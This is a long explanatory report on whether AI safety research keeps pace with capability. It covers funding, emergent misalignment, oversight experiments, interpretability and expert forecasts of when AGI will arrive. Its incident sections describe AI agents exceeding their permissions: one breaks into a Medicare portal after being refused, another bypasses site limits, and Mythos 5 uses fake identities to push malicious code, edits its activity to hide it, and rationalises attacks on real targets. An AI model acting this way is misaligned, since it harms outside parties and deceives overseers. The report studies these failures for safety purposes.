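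Those internal budgets may well be the largest item, but outsiders cannot see them. The spending that companies disclose is mostly support for other people's research, and the sums are small by their standards. A Google DeepMind fund gives out $5 million to $15 million a year, and in February 2026 OpenAI committed $7.5 million to an alignment fund that the UK AI Security Institute set up. The chipmaker Nvidia has promised computing power worth $250 million over five years for British research on the safety and security of AI agents.

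In a 2024 article in *Science*, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other scientists called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. Outsiders cannot check whether any company does. Judging by the conference papers, the field as a whole seems far from a third, although papers are a poor measure of spending.

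More money would not turn into research straight away. PierreChuzeville modelled what would happen if the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders began to give away their wealth in 2028. In the main scenario, annual funding for strict AI safety jumps to $6.84 billion, but the field can use only $0.92 billion well that year and doesn't catch up with the funding until 2033. PierreChuzeville doesn't offer the scenario as a forecast, and its 2027 figure of $0.41 billion already looks low beside what Coefficient Giving expects to commit in 2026, even allowing for Coefficient's broader category. The bottleneck is still real, because new organisations have to find and train people before they produce anything.

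One way around this is to have AI do the research. Resolution, a new alignment research organisation, received $160 million from Coefficient Giving in 2026, almost three-quarters of PierreChuzeville's total for the entire field in 2025. It plans to automate much of its research because it believes the best AI systems can now make real progress on alignment theory. If that works, a safety organisation could grow by buying computing power instead of hiring.

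### Computing power

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a "Superalignment" team, led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and its head of alignment, Jan Leike, to work out how to align superintelligence. It promised to dedicate 20% of the computing power it had already secured to the problem over the next four years.

Six people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that it never got anything close to the 20%. Its share came through OpenAI's ordinary budget, which managers reassessed every quarter. One of the six said that OpenAI had never settled how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 5% in each of the four years, or 1% or 2% in each of the first three years and most of it in the last.

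OpenAI dissolved the team in 2024. Two years later, according to Tech Brew, The New Yorker reported that the team's share had been around 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware. These accounts rely heavily on unnamed insiders, some of whom may have left on bad terms, and the two outlets may have spoken to the same people. On a generous reading, the promise also allowed for a slow start, so a small share in the first year didn't strictly break it, but this made the promise too loose for the team to hold the company to it.

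Even if OpenAI had kept its promise, safety's share would probably have shrunk. The 20% applied to the computing power the company had secured by July 2023, and its total has grown enormously since. To use invented numbers, if it had secured 100 units by then and went on to use 1,000 over the next four years, the team's full 20 units would have been 2% of the total.

A safety team's share of computing power matters more now than it did in 2023, because how much the team can do increasingly depends on how many AI agents it can run. The Future of Life Institute surveys companies about their safety staff, but not about how much computing power those staff get.

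### Plans

The institute's index instead rates companies on whether they have a credible plan. For the Summer 2026 edition, institute staff collected evidence on 37 indicators in six categories, and seven outside experts graded the nine companies. The category closest to the control problem, "existential safety", covers a company's published strategy, its monitoring of the AI systems it uses internally, its safety research, and its support for outside researchers. The table shows the grades and the institute's count of papers on extreme risks.

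| Company | Existential safety grade | Safety papers, 2023 to May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | D+ | 46 |
| OpenAI | D+ | 28 |
| Google DeepMind | D | 40 |
| Meta | F | 9 |
| Alibaba Cloud | F | 4 |
| xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Mistral | F | 0 each |

The Future of Life Institute states on its web page and in its two-page summary that "No company exceeds C-" in this category. The highest grade in the tables of both the summary and the full report is D+, so the sentence is true but would naturally lead a reader to think, wrongly, that some company got a C-.

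On the reviewers' scale, a D means a weak strategy with vague or incomplete plans, and an F means no credible strategy. The reviewers ranked the top three companies above the rest for their research and their support of outsiders, but found no explicit strategy even at those three. None of the nine companies has published a numerical limit on the chance that its control methods will fail.

When the institute asked, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Z.ai all said they had a plan to keep artificial general intelligence controllable, safe and beneficial. OpenAI pointed to its recent safety research and a published statement of its principles. Z.ai said its plan was internal because the field was moving fast and the solutions were still uncertain. Much of their disagreement with the institute is about what counts as a plan. The institute wants research agendas that are "highly likely to solve the core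 alignment and control problems". Nobody knows how to solve those problems, so it would be surprising if any company met that standard.

The institute is also a party to the debate. It published the 2025 letter calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, and one of the 37 indicators is whether a company has endorsed that letter. That indicator falls under information sharing, so it doesn't affect the existential safety grades. But the institute chose the reviewers, including Stuart Russell, who has argued for years that the standard way of building AI is unsafe. It publishes only the average grades, so outsiders can't tell whether one or two harsh graders pulled them down.

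Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer the survey. The reviewers relied mainly on public documents, so an F for one of these companies may partly reflect secrecy. Secrecy is a weaker explanation for Meta and Z.ai, which answered and still failed. Readers who distrust the grades can still read the documents the institute collected, which is probably the better use of the index.

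### From inputs to a gap

All these figures measure effort. Using them to estimate the safety gap, which is a gap in knowledge, would require knowing how much work safety takes.

If solving the control problem takes r times as much research as building superhuman AI, and both efforts start together and grow at the same rate, safety needs a share of r/(1 + r) of the research to finish at the same time. If safety takes a tenth as much work as capability, that share is about 9%, which the conferences had nearly reached in 2026. If it takes half as much, the share is a third, which is what Bengio and Hinton's group asked for. If it takes ten times as much, the share is just over 90%. Nobody knows r. Past efforts are little help in estimating it because their sizes vary so much. The Apollo programme employed about 400,000 people, while Isaac Newton worked out the law of gravitation largely alone.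 The argument that safety must be losing because it gets only a few percent of the papers assumes that r is large, which would have to be argued separately.

Growth in the counts is not conclusive either. The conferences accepted more than 100 times as many safety papers in 2026 as in 2019, but people are not 100 times better at controlling AI. Some of the growth may also come from changes in how researchers describe their work. As safety has become a more respectable topic, they have had more reason to mention it in their abstracts, and a classifier based on abstracts will count those papers.

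Some research, such as training on human feedback, also advances both safety and capability. The conference count includes 457 papers on alignment training, a fifth of the safety total, and many of them presumably make models more useful as well as better behaved. Moving all of them to the capability side would cut safety's share over the eight years from 4.2% to 3.4%. That would be too strict, because getting models to reliably do what people ask is part of the goal of safety research. But if research brings both control and superhuman AI closer, counting it only as safety overstates how well safety is keeping up with capability.

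There are still good reasons to think that safety research could use more resources. Few papers address the control problem directly, the companies won't say how many people or how much computing power they assign to it, and the one company that promised a definite amount of computing power reportedly delivered a small fraction of it. But this evidence doesn't show how far safety research is behind capability research.

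Someone who expects human-level AI to be decades away can hope for a far larger safety field by then. If the number of technical safety workers kept doubling every three years, it would grow from 600 in 2025 to about 1,900 by 2030 and about 61,000 by 2045. However, OpenAI's staff grew about three times as fast as the safety field between 2021 and 2025.

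## What experiments and incidents show about controlling current systems

By 2026 there is a good deal of direct evidence about how well control works, because companies now give AI agents real tasks, tools and sometimes internet connections. This evidence is a better test than the number of staff and papers, since a small field could still have found methods that work.

The evidence comes from controlled experiments and from incidents. In an experiment, researchers change one thing, such as a model's training data, and compare the result with an unchanged model. This lets them identify causes, but only under the conditions they set up. An incident is something an AI system did that nobody planned. Incidents show what can happen outside the laboratory, but there is usually no comparison case to help identify the cause, and incidents that nobody notices go unreported.

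### Side effects of training

Companies shape a model's behaviour mostly through training, so it matters whether training changes only what they meant to change. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained a model to write computer code with hidden security holes. It then gave hostile or harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect researchers call *emergent misalignment*. The effect disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a good reason, such as a class on computer security, so the code alone was not the cause.

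*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports a similar case. After researchers trained Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, on risky financial data, the share of its answers that counted as misaligned rose from 0% to 40.7%, and its score on an honesty test fell from 56.3% to 46.2%. They then tried to repair the model by *steering*, which means adding a chosen pattern to a model's internal activity while it writes. The pattern they added was linked to honesty and came from the original model. One version of the repair raised the honesty score to 79.4%, which on its own would have made the repaired model look better than the original, but 24.2% of its answers were still misaligned.

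In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that the damage from narrow training is broad but uneven, and that a model's internal activity before this training partly predicts which questions it will later answer badly. They also varied the training schedule, hoping to find a model that learned the narrow task equally well without the wider damage, but found no convincing example.

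Companies sometimes reward bad behaviour by accident, even if none would choose bad data on purpose as these researchers did. Anthropic wrote in September 2026 that it had renewed its efforts to fix or remove training tasks that encourage misaligned behaviour. The experiments show that a small mistake in one area can spread to others, and that a repair can look more complete than it is. They don't show how often such accidents happen in commercial training.

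### Weaker supervisors and stronger systems

Training also depends on someone judging the model's work, which becomes difficult when the model is better at the work than the judge. Collin Burns and colleagues on OpenAI's Superalignment team tested a small version of this problem in 2023. They trained GPT-4 on labels from a much weaker model, about as capable as GPT-2, which got many of them wrong. GPT-4 performed better than the weaker model, but usually much worse than when it was trained on correct labels.

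The stronger model in that experiment was not trying to mislead anyone, but in the contests studied in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, 2025), it was. The paper treats oversight as a game between an overseer and a more capable opponent, and measures how results in four games depend on the players' general ability. It expresses ability in Elo ratings, the system used in chess, where a player rated 400 points above another should score about ten points out of every eleven.

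Engels was particularly interested in *nested oversight*, in which a trusted model supervises a somewhat stronger one, and people then trust the stronger one to supervise the next. Across a gap of 400 points, the estimated success rates were:

| Game | Oversight succeeds |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia (a party game about finding hidden enemies) | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

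The overseers' success rates fall further when the system they supervise is even stronger. In the two worst games, the overseers did about as well as a chess player rated 400 points below the opponent.

These are estimates from simplified games, and a real overseer may have advantages that the games leave out, such as a company's ability to rerun a model thousands of times or disconnect it from the internet. The large difference between Debate and the other games also suggests that the form of supervision matters a lot, so better forms may exist. But a chain of supervisors works only if every link works. If each link works 95% of the time and failures are independent, a chain of ten works about 60% of the time (0.95 to the tenth power). OpenAI's hope of having AI systems do much of the alignment research depends on roughly this kind of chain.

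### Reading a model's internal activity

A supervisor who could read a model's internal workings would not have to rely on its answers. Developers can inspect every number in a neural network, as Belrose and Pope point out, and for years interpretability researchers hoped to use those numbers to explain fully how a model works.

Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes researchers' difficulties in finding how AI systems represent concepts. Researchers first looked for single neurons that stood for single concepts, but found that a concept usually corresponds to a combination of neurons. From 2023 they used smaller AI systems to map these combinations. Early results on very simple networks were good, but the maps of real language models were disappointing. Different teams mapped the same model and got different results. A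 combination that seemed to mean "God" might also respond to anything vaguely awe-inspiring, or to unrelated text. When researchers tried to use the maps for practical tasks such as detecting lies, simpler methods generally worked equally well.

Two of the leading interpretability teams have since changed their aims. Google DeepMind's team announced in December 2025 that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific safety problems and measuring whether its methods help (Smith et al., *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*). A year later, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) described a similar change at Anthropic, from pursuing a complete understanding of models' mechanisms to favouring work that could improve safety within about 18 months. It gives both difficulty and urgency as reasons, since Anthropic needs to investigate misbehaviour that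 has already happened.

Translating a model's internal activity into ordinary language is part of what replaced the old goal. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model together. One copy turns a snapshot of internal activity into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the snapshot from the description alone. If the rebuilt snapshot is close to the original, the description must have preserved much of the information. When Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release, it used this method to find cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so.

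The training rewards descriptions that help with rebuilding, which are not necessarily true, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their main findings by other methods. Anthropic already bases some of its working monitors on such tools, but Lindsey does not consider the tools reliable enough to be a main defence.

Some researchers think the field gave up on fuller understanding too early. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* describes how Nick Cammarata of the startup Goodfire re-examined GPT-2 XL, an early language model with 307,200 neurons. In 2023 he could interpret 1.7% of them. In October 2026, using modern AI tools, he judged that about 70% of a random sample of 500 had one main meaning. If that holds for today's far larger models, it would be a big advance. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind doubts this would be enough, because a neuron with an innocent meaning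 could still contribute to a harmful plan when it fires with others. Safety requires knowing that nothing important is missing, and even finding a meaning for every neuron wouldn't establish that.

### Tests that models can recognise

Companies can't fully interpret the inner workings of their models, so they depend heavily on observing how the models behave. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that testing before release had become less reliable because models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, but most such measures are voluntary, and unreliable tests weaken any framework that depends on their results.

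OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports a study in which models that often reasoned about what a test was meant to check respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. This is the opposite of what one would expect if models behaved better when they noticed a test. Models with better test scores still tended to behave better in use, so the tests were useful for comparing models even though they gave the wrong rate of misbehaviour.

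There are encouraging results too. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, checked whether two Claude models would sabotage safety research they were helping with. AISI found that neither did so spontaneously, and that both refused to help with safety work much less often than earlier models had. However, one of them, Mythos Preview, was about twice as likely as an older model to continue sabotage that was already under way. AISI could not rule out that the models behaved well because they recognised the test.

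Reading a model's written reasoning used to help with this, but it is becoming less informative. According to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

### Incidents during ordinary tasks

In June 2026, OpenAI had an agent look up figures on public medical spending in Australia as part of an internal test. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages that the government released to parliament to reconstruct what happened next. The agent tried to get non-public data from a national health institute and failed. It then turned to a statistics portal run for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. Early on June 19, it found a flaw that let it run instructions on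 the server, and it retrieved both public and non-public data. The agent had been given the task of researching spending, and it decided on its own to break in after being refused.

The harm was slight. OpenAI found no sign that the agent had reached patient records, and the non-public material it accessed consisted of aggregate statistics and internal file names. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

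The disclosure went much worse. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by August 12, but the company did not notify the Australian government until September 10, 83 days after the break-in, when it emailed an inbox meant for tips from the public. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days later. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reported that OpenAI said it had needed the time for "validating and investigating the facts". The government's own defences had missed the intrusion completely, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) notes that the official investigation would also look into why.

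Anthropic found a larger number of less serious cases. Its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) describes Claude models exploiting a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting sensitive forms on real websites (some belonging to US government agencies), getting around tokens or fees that restricted access to data, and using link-shortening services to avoid limits on one of their own tools.

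Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* gives details that help separate two kinds of failure. The first looks like carelessness. On July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 was carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it sent the Philadelphia police a made-up tip about an unsolved homicide. Its instructions did not forbid submitting forms, and Anthropic thinks it was inventing sample content, not trying to deceive anyone. In the second kind, a model uses its skill to get past an obstacle, as the Medicare agent did. When Claude Mythos Preview ran into an error in a university's online analysis tool, it found a flaw in the university's server and used that flaw to finish its calculations.

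The police system marked the tip as spam, so no detective acted on it. Anthropic did not discover the tip until September 28, more than two months later. The department called the delay "unacceptable". Anthropic has since cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

### Incidents during hacking tests

The most serious behaviour came from agents that testers had told to hack one target but that attacked others. In July 2026 AISI gave seven models a practice challenge to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 accounted for 17, in 9 of its 43 runs. The other two came from a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

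In the worst case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and created false identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm. AISI's security staff noticed unusual network traffic on July 28, stopped the tests within about an hour and published an account a week later.

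The runs were not independent, which makes the rate of 9 in 43, or about one in five, hard to interpret. One agent left public messages offering to cooperate with others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused its accounts. A faulty prompt also contributed to the result by leading some agents to believe that the challenge had no permitted solution. The prompt can't explain every case, because in some runs an agent went out of bounds even though it had the instructions it needed.

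Anthropic had four similar incidents in its own tests. Testers told Claude models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake had left the models connected. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed, and used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with a name like its fictional target's, copied user data in bulk and deleted records. An internal research model broke into other people's accounts but stopped when it identified them as real. Anthropic disclosed these three incidents on July 30. Its first search had missed the fourth, which happened in January. Anthropic found it in August and disclosed it on September 9.

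| Incident | Known harm | Time until the public heard |
|---|---|---|
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 attacks outside systems | Unauthorised access | About 8 months |
| OpenAI agent enters Medicare portal | Statistics and file names exposed | 14 weeks |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 sends false police tip | None known; marked as spam | About 12 weeks |
| Mythos 5 attacks software project in AISI test | None found | About 1 week |

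LeCun's build-first approach works only if somebody notices the failures, so delays in noticing them matter. AISI noticed quickly because its staff happened to be watching for strange traffic. The companies found several of their cases only by searching old records.

### Why Mythos 5 kept going

Both Anthropic and AISI later recreated these incidents in simulations, mainly to find out whether Mythos 5 had been genuinely confused about what was real.

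At first Anthropic thought so, and in July it described its incidents as closer to operational failures. It changed its mind after further tests. It showed other copies of Mythos 5 the same evidence piece by piece, without the history of the task, and they were much more likely to recognise a real system. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it carry on. Unambiguous proof that the internet was real made the model stop, but weaker evidence made little difference.

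Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion from AISI's simulations in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. Mythos 5 often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. When the researchers edited the summary the model worked from to say that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, its attack rate did not fall, according to The Indian Express's *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. The model also wrongly argued that real targets were simulated but never that simulated targets were real, though honest confusion should have produced some errors of both kinds.

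The problem is particularly bad in Mythos 5, but Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in other companies' models. The problem also makes written reasoning less useful as a safeguard, because an explanation that looks sincere may be a rationalisation. Anthropic found that one type of monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 incident.

### How alarming the incidents are

None of these agents seems to have had a goal beyond finishing its task. Anthropic found no sign of wider goals or attempts to evade oversight in its four cases, and AISI also thinks its agents were trying to solve the challenge. The incidents therefore support Wiener's worry, that a machine will pursue its assigned purpose in ways people did not want, much more than they support Bostrom's treacherous turn. The agent that disguised its activity on the software project is a partial exception, although it too was working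 on the challenge.

The testers had also removed protections that ordinary customers' models have. AISI switched off the filters that block dangerous hacking and deliberately allowed internet access. Anthropic calculates that the filters on its public model Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* explains that the company has also added a system that stops an agent from attacking its test environment or using unexpected internet access. These are real improvements, but Anthropic checked them against incidents it already knew about, which is an easier test than blocking incidents it hasn't anticipated.

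The missing safeguards also only partly excuse the Medicare agent's behavior. The agent lacked them because OpenAI was using it internally, and companies use their most capable models internally before anyone else gets them. If an uncontrollable system ever appears, it will probably appear first during internal use.

Newer models do better. In Anthropic's recreation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. For a replay of the AISI incident, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari) reports a rate of 83% for Mythos 5 and 0% to 13% for three other models.

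But newer models also said more often that they were being tested, and the two organisations disagree about what this means. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes the dispute as being over whether better training or better recognition of tests explains the results. Anthropic has some evidence for training, since adding more alignment tasks reduced biased reasoning on a separate evaluation. Recognition is hard to rule out because every replay is a simulation, so a model that says so is correct. Both explanations may be partly true. Even if training explains the results, 30% is a very high rate for severe harm, and Anthropic's tests before release had given no warning that Mythos 5 was this bad.

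### Systems more capable than their overseers

All of these findings depend on people being able to check the outcome afterwards. In Engels' games, the researchers know who won, and Burns's team could grade GPT-4 against the correct answers. Nobody would have the answers for a system that surpasses every available judge, so an experiment can only use a weak model and a somewhat stronger one as stand-ins for the supervisor and the system. No such experiment can test the assumption that its results carry over to people supervising a superintelligence.

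Evidence from incidents is limited in a different way, by what reviewers can detect. Investigators understood these incidents because the agents left records that people and other AI systems could follow. Anthropic's second search covered about 481 million transcripts, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged for signs of internet access. The search found nothing else as severe as the four known incidents. That is reassuring as long as the reviewer is about as capable as the models it reviews, but much less so if a model is better at hiding its actions than the reviewer is at finding them. Few recorded incidents could then mean either that control was working or that it had failed unnoticed.

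Failures in current systems are informative about stronger ones, though some more than others. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, sometimes submitted forms because it expected another confirmation page. A more capable model should make fewer such mistakes. The Medicare agent got in because it was good at finding software flaws. If its successors are just as likely to keep trying after a refusal, their greater ability will get them past obstacles that would have stopped it.

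## What surveys and panels say about the date, and how it moved

Researchers have been asking each other when far more capable AI will arrive since at least 1972, when Donald Michie, a British AI pioneer, polled 67 computer scientists. The research group AI Impacts lists 20 such surveys in *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015, last updated in January 2024). One of the best known, Müller and Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), combined answers from four groups of experts.

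| Year | Who answered | Number | Level of AI | Middle date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1972 | Computer scientists (Michie) | 67 | Intelligence "at adult human level" | 2022 |
| 2009 | Attendees of an AGI conference (AGI-09) | 21 | Passes the Turing test | 2040 |
| 2012–13 | Four expert groups (Müller and Bostrom) | 170 | Does most jobs at least as well as a typical person | 2040 |
| 2016 | Machine-learning authors | 259 | HLMI | 2061 |
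| 2019 | Machine-learning authors (Baobao Zhang and colleagues) | 296 | Beats typical paid workers at almost all economically relevant tasks | 2059 |
| 2022 | Machine-learning authors | 461 | HLMI | 2060 |
| 2023 | AI authors | 1,714 | HLMI | 2047 |

Katja Grace of AI Impacts led the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys, which form one series. Michie asked for a plain prediction, while the other surveys asked when the chance would reach 50%.

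The dates get later after 2013 and earlier again after 2022. Much of the first change probably comes from who answered and what the researchers asked. The 2009 survey and the largest of Müller and Bostrom's groups drew respondents from conferences on artificial general intelligence (AGI). AI Impacts expects people who work on AGI to give early dates, because people are more likely to join a project they think will succeed and usually underestimate how long their own projects will take. The definition also changed from a machine that does most jobs as well as a typical person to one that does every task better and more cheaply, which should be much harder to build.

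The date also depends on which average is used. The median in Müller and Bostrom's survey was 2040, but the mean was 2081. Respondents could pick any year up to 5000, so a few very late answers pulled the mean up, and no answer could be early enough to offset them.

### How the 2023 survey arrived at 2047

Grace and colleagues emailed about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI venues in 2022 and offered them $50 each. 2,778 people answered at least one question. To keep the survey short, they showed most questions to only some respondents, so the HLMI date is based on answers from 1,714 people and the date for full automation of labor on answers from 774. The survey is still the latest in its series, and in early 2026 Sarma and colleagues called it the most recent large-scale survey of experts.

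Half of the respondents were given three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and estimated how many years it would take for the probability of HLMI to reach each one. The other half were given three periods (10, 20 and 40 years for HLMI) and estimated the probability of HLMI within each.

The researchers then turned each person's three points into a curve showing the probability of HLMI by every future year. They used gamma distributions, whose curves start at zero today and can stretch far into the future. They averaged these curves year by year. If three people's curves gave 5%, 40% and 90% for 2040, the average would be 45%. The combined curve reaches 50% in 2047.

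Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reran the analysis with different methods. Two numbers determine a gamma curve's shape, so it usually can't pass through three points. One respondent gave a milestone a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave it 99.98%. But these bad fits hardly affected the overall result.

Other choices in the analysis had a large effect on the date. Adamczewski combined the questions about HLMI and full automation with equal weight, used the median curve instead of the mean, and got a 50% date of 2073. He has very little confidence that the median is the better choice, and the later date comes largely from including the answers about full automation. Two reasonable analyses of the same answers can differ by 26 years, though his date isn't necessarily better than 2047.

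He also showed how much the respondents disagreed. A quarter of them gave full automation of all tasks or occupations less than a 1% chance by 2048, and another quarter gave it more than 60%. The narrow band around the average curve in the published charts shows only how precisely the survey measured the average, though a casual reader could mistake it for agreement.

### What moved between 2016 and 2023

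| | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, 10% chance | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| HLMI, 50% chance | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Full automation of labor, 10% chance | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| Full automation of labor, 50% chance | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

The 50% date for HLMI moved by one year in the six years to 2022, then by thirteen years in little more than a year. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the last two surveys, which may well explain much of the change. The 2023 survey covered six venues instead of two, but this seems to have made little difference, since respondents from the old and new venues gave HLMI dates about three months apart.

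Between 2016 and 2023, researchers' 50% date for HLMI moved earlier, but their 10% date moved slightly later, so they did not see a very early arrival as more likely. Forecasts also moved later for 15 of the 18 tasks that Grace and colleagues compared across the two surveys, such as folding laundry or writing a bestseller.

These answers don't strictly contradict each other, because the HLMI date depends on the last task machines master. Dates for near-term tasks can also slip without anyone becoming more pessimistic. Someone who answered "ten years" in both 2016 and 2023 gave a date seven years later the second time. But it is odd to expect most tasks later and HLMI much earlier, so researchers probably don't work out their HLMI date from forecasts of particular tasks.

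### Answers that depend on the question

The 50% dates for HLMI and full automation of labor are 69 years apart, although a machine that could do every task could presumably do every job. The researchers randomly assigned each respondent one of the two questions, so a difference between the groups can't easily explain the gap. The 2023 forecasts also put HLMI earlier than solving a famous open mathematics problem, automating surgery and automating AI research, even though HLMI by definition includes all three.

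Grace and colleagues don't know why people give earlier dates for HLMI than for full automation. Only the HLMI question included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. The question about full automation came after questions on four particular jobs and a request to name one of the last jobs that machines would take over. Thinking about a hard job may make full automation seem further away. Of the seven papers Adamczewski found that cited either figure from the 2023 survey, six gave only the earlier one, for HLMI.

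Forecasts also differ greatly depending on whether people are asked for a year or a probability. The combined forecast reached 50% in 17 years when people were given probabilities and asked for years, but in 34 years when they were given years and asked for probabilities. The raw answers differed in the same way. The median person asked when the chance would reach 50% said 20 years, while the median person asked for the probability within 20 years said 30%. However, *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), which covers a 2024 survey on when AI might have experiences of its own, reports no significant difference between the two ways of asking.

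Most respondents therefore can't have had a firm date in mind. If they had, changing the form of the question would have moved their answers by only a year or two. Instead, answers to the two forms differed by 17 years, which is more than the 13-year shift that attracted so much attention.

The evidence for the shift is stronger than the evidence for the date. The 2022 and 2023 surveys used the same mix of questions, so a constant bias from the wording would mostly cancel out. Being given fixed years led people to forecast later dates, but even the 2023 respondents who were given them put HLMI 34 years away, slightly closer than the 37 years in the combined 2022 forecast. It is reasonable to conclude that researchers came to expect HLMI substantially sooner over that year, but 2047 is not a precise estimate.

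The 2023 survey also included a less direct estimate. Respondents said how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they began working in it, and the researchers extrapolated from that rate. The median result was 19 years. The economist Robin Hanson had earlier put a similar question to about ten AI experts, and most of their answers implied more than 200 years. Hanson's sample was tiny and informal, but the difference is a reason not to trust a method just because it relies on past progress.

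### Who answered and who didn't

Only 15% of the people who received the 2023 survey took part. That is normal for such a large survey, but the other 85% might have different opinions. Grace and colleagues tried to keep this from skewing the results by paying participants and describing the subject vaguely as the future of AI progress. Their emails did link to earlier surveys, where invitees could find out more.

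The survey team also looked up public information on 369 people who responded and 589 who didn't. People working in industry were 61% as common among the respondents as among the others, and women 66% as common. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average invitee. Neither citations nor time in the field had a significant effect on the dates people gave for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). The region where they had studied did have a significant effect, and those who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI about 11 years earlier than the rest. People in Asia were slightly less likely to respond, so correcting for this would make the combined date slightly earlier.

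Only 7.6% of respondents had thought "a great deal" about when HLMI would arrive. People with strong views are therefore less likely to have dominated the survey, but most of the answers came from people with no special knowledge of the question.

The checks are good evidence against a large bias from seniority or career. They can't rule out a bias in opinion among people with similar publication records, because those records don't show attitudes toward human-level AI. A professor who finds talk of human-level AI silly may be less likely to spend 16 minutes, the estimated median time, answering questions about it, and one who finds it alarming may be more likely to.

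### A panel of experts and superforecasters

The most useful newer evidence comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and policy researchers. It also surveys superforecasters, people who have predicted accurately in forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitics. Experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025).

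The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's forecasts about AGI, made between April 20 and May 11, 2026. AGI was defined as a commercial system that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. Assuming they do, the median expert's date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median date of 2047.

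The dates leave out the 20% chance that most panelists won't agree this century. Including it gives a 20% chance by 2039 (0.8 × 0.25), 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the chance reaches 50% in the late 2050s. These figures are approximate because the median answers to the two questions may come from different people.

The panelists also had to predict what the panel itself would say. If they expected to argue for years over whether a system met the definition, their forecasts would be later than their own dates for the technology. The institute has had trouble with this kind of question before. It reported experts' forecasts of the share of panelists who would choose a "rapid progress" scenario as though they were the probability of the scenario, and changed the wording after critics objected.

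The panel has no earlier answer to its AGI question, so it can't show how the date moved. It did repeat a question about how important AI will be by 2040, on a scale where 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Over nine months the average rose modestly, from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts who answered both times and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters.

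### Metaculus and other volunteers

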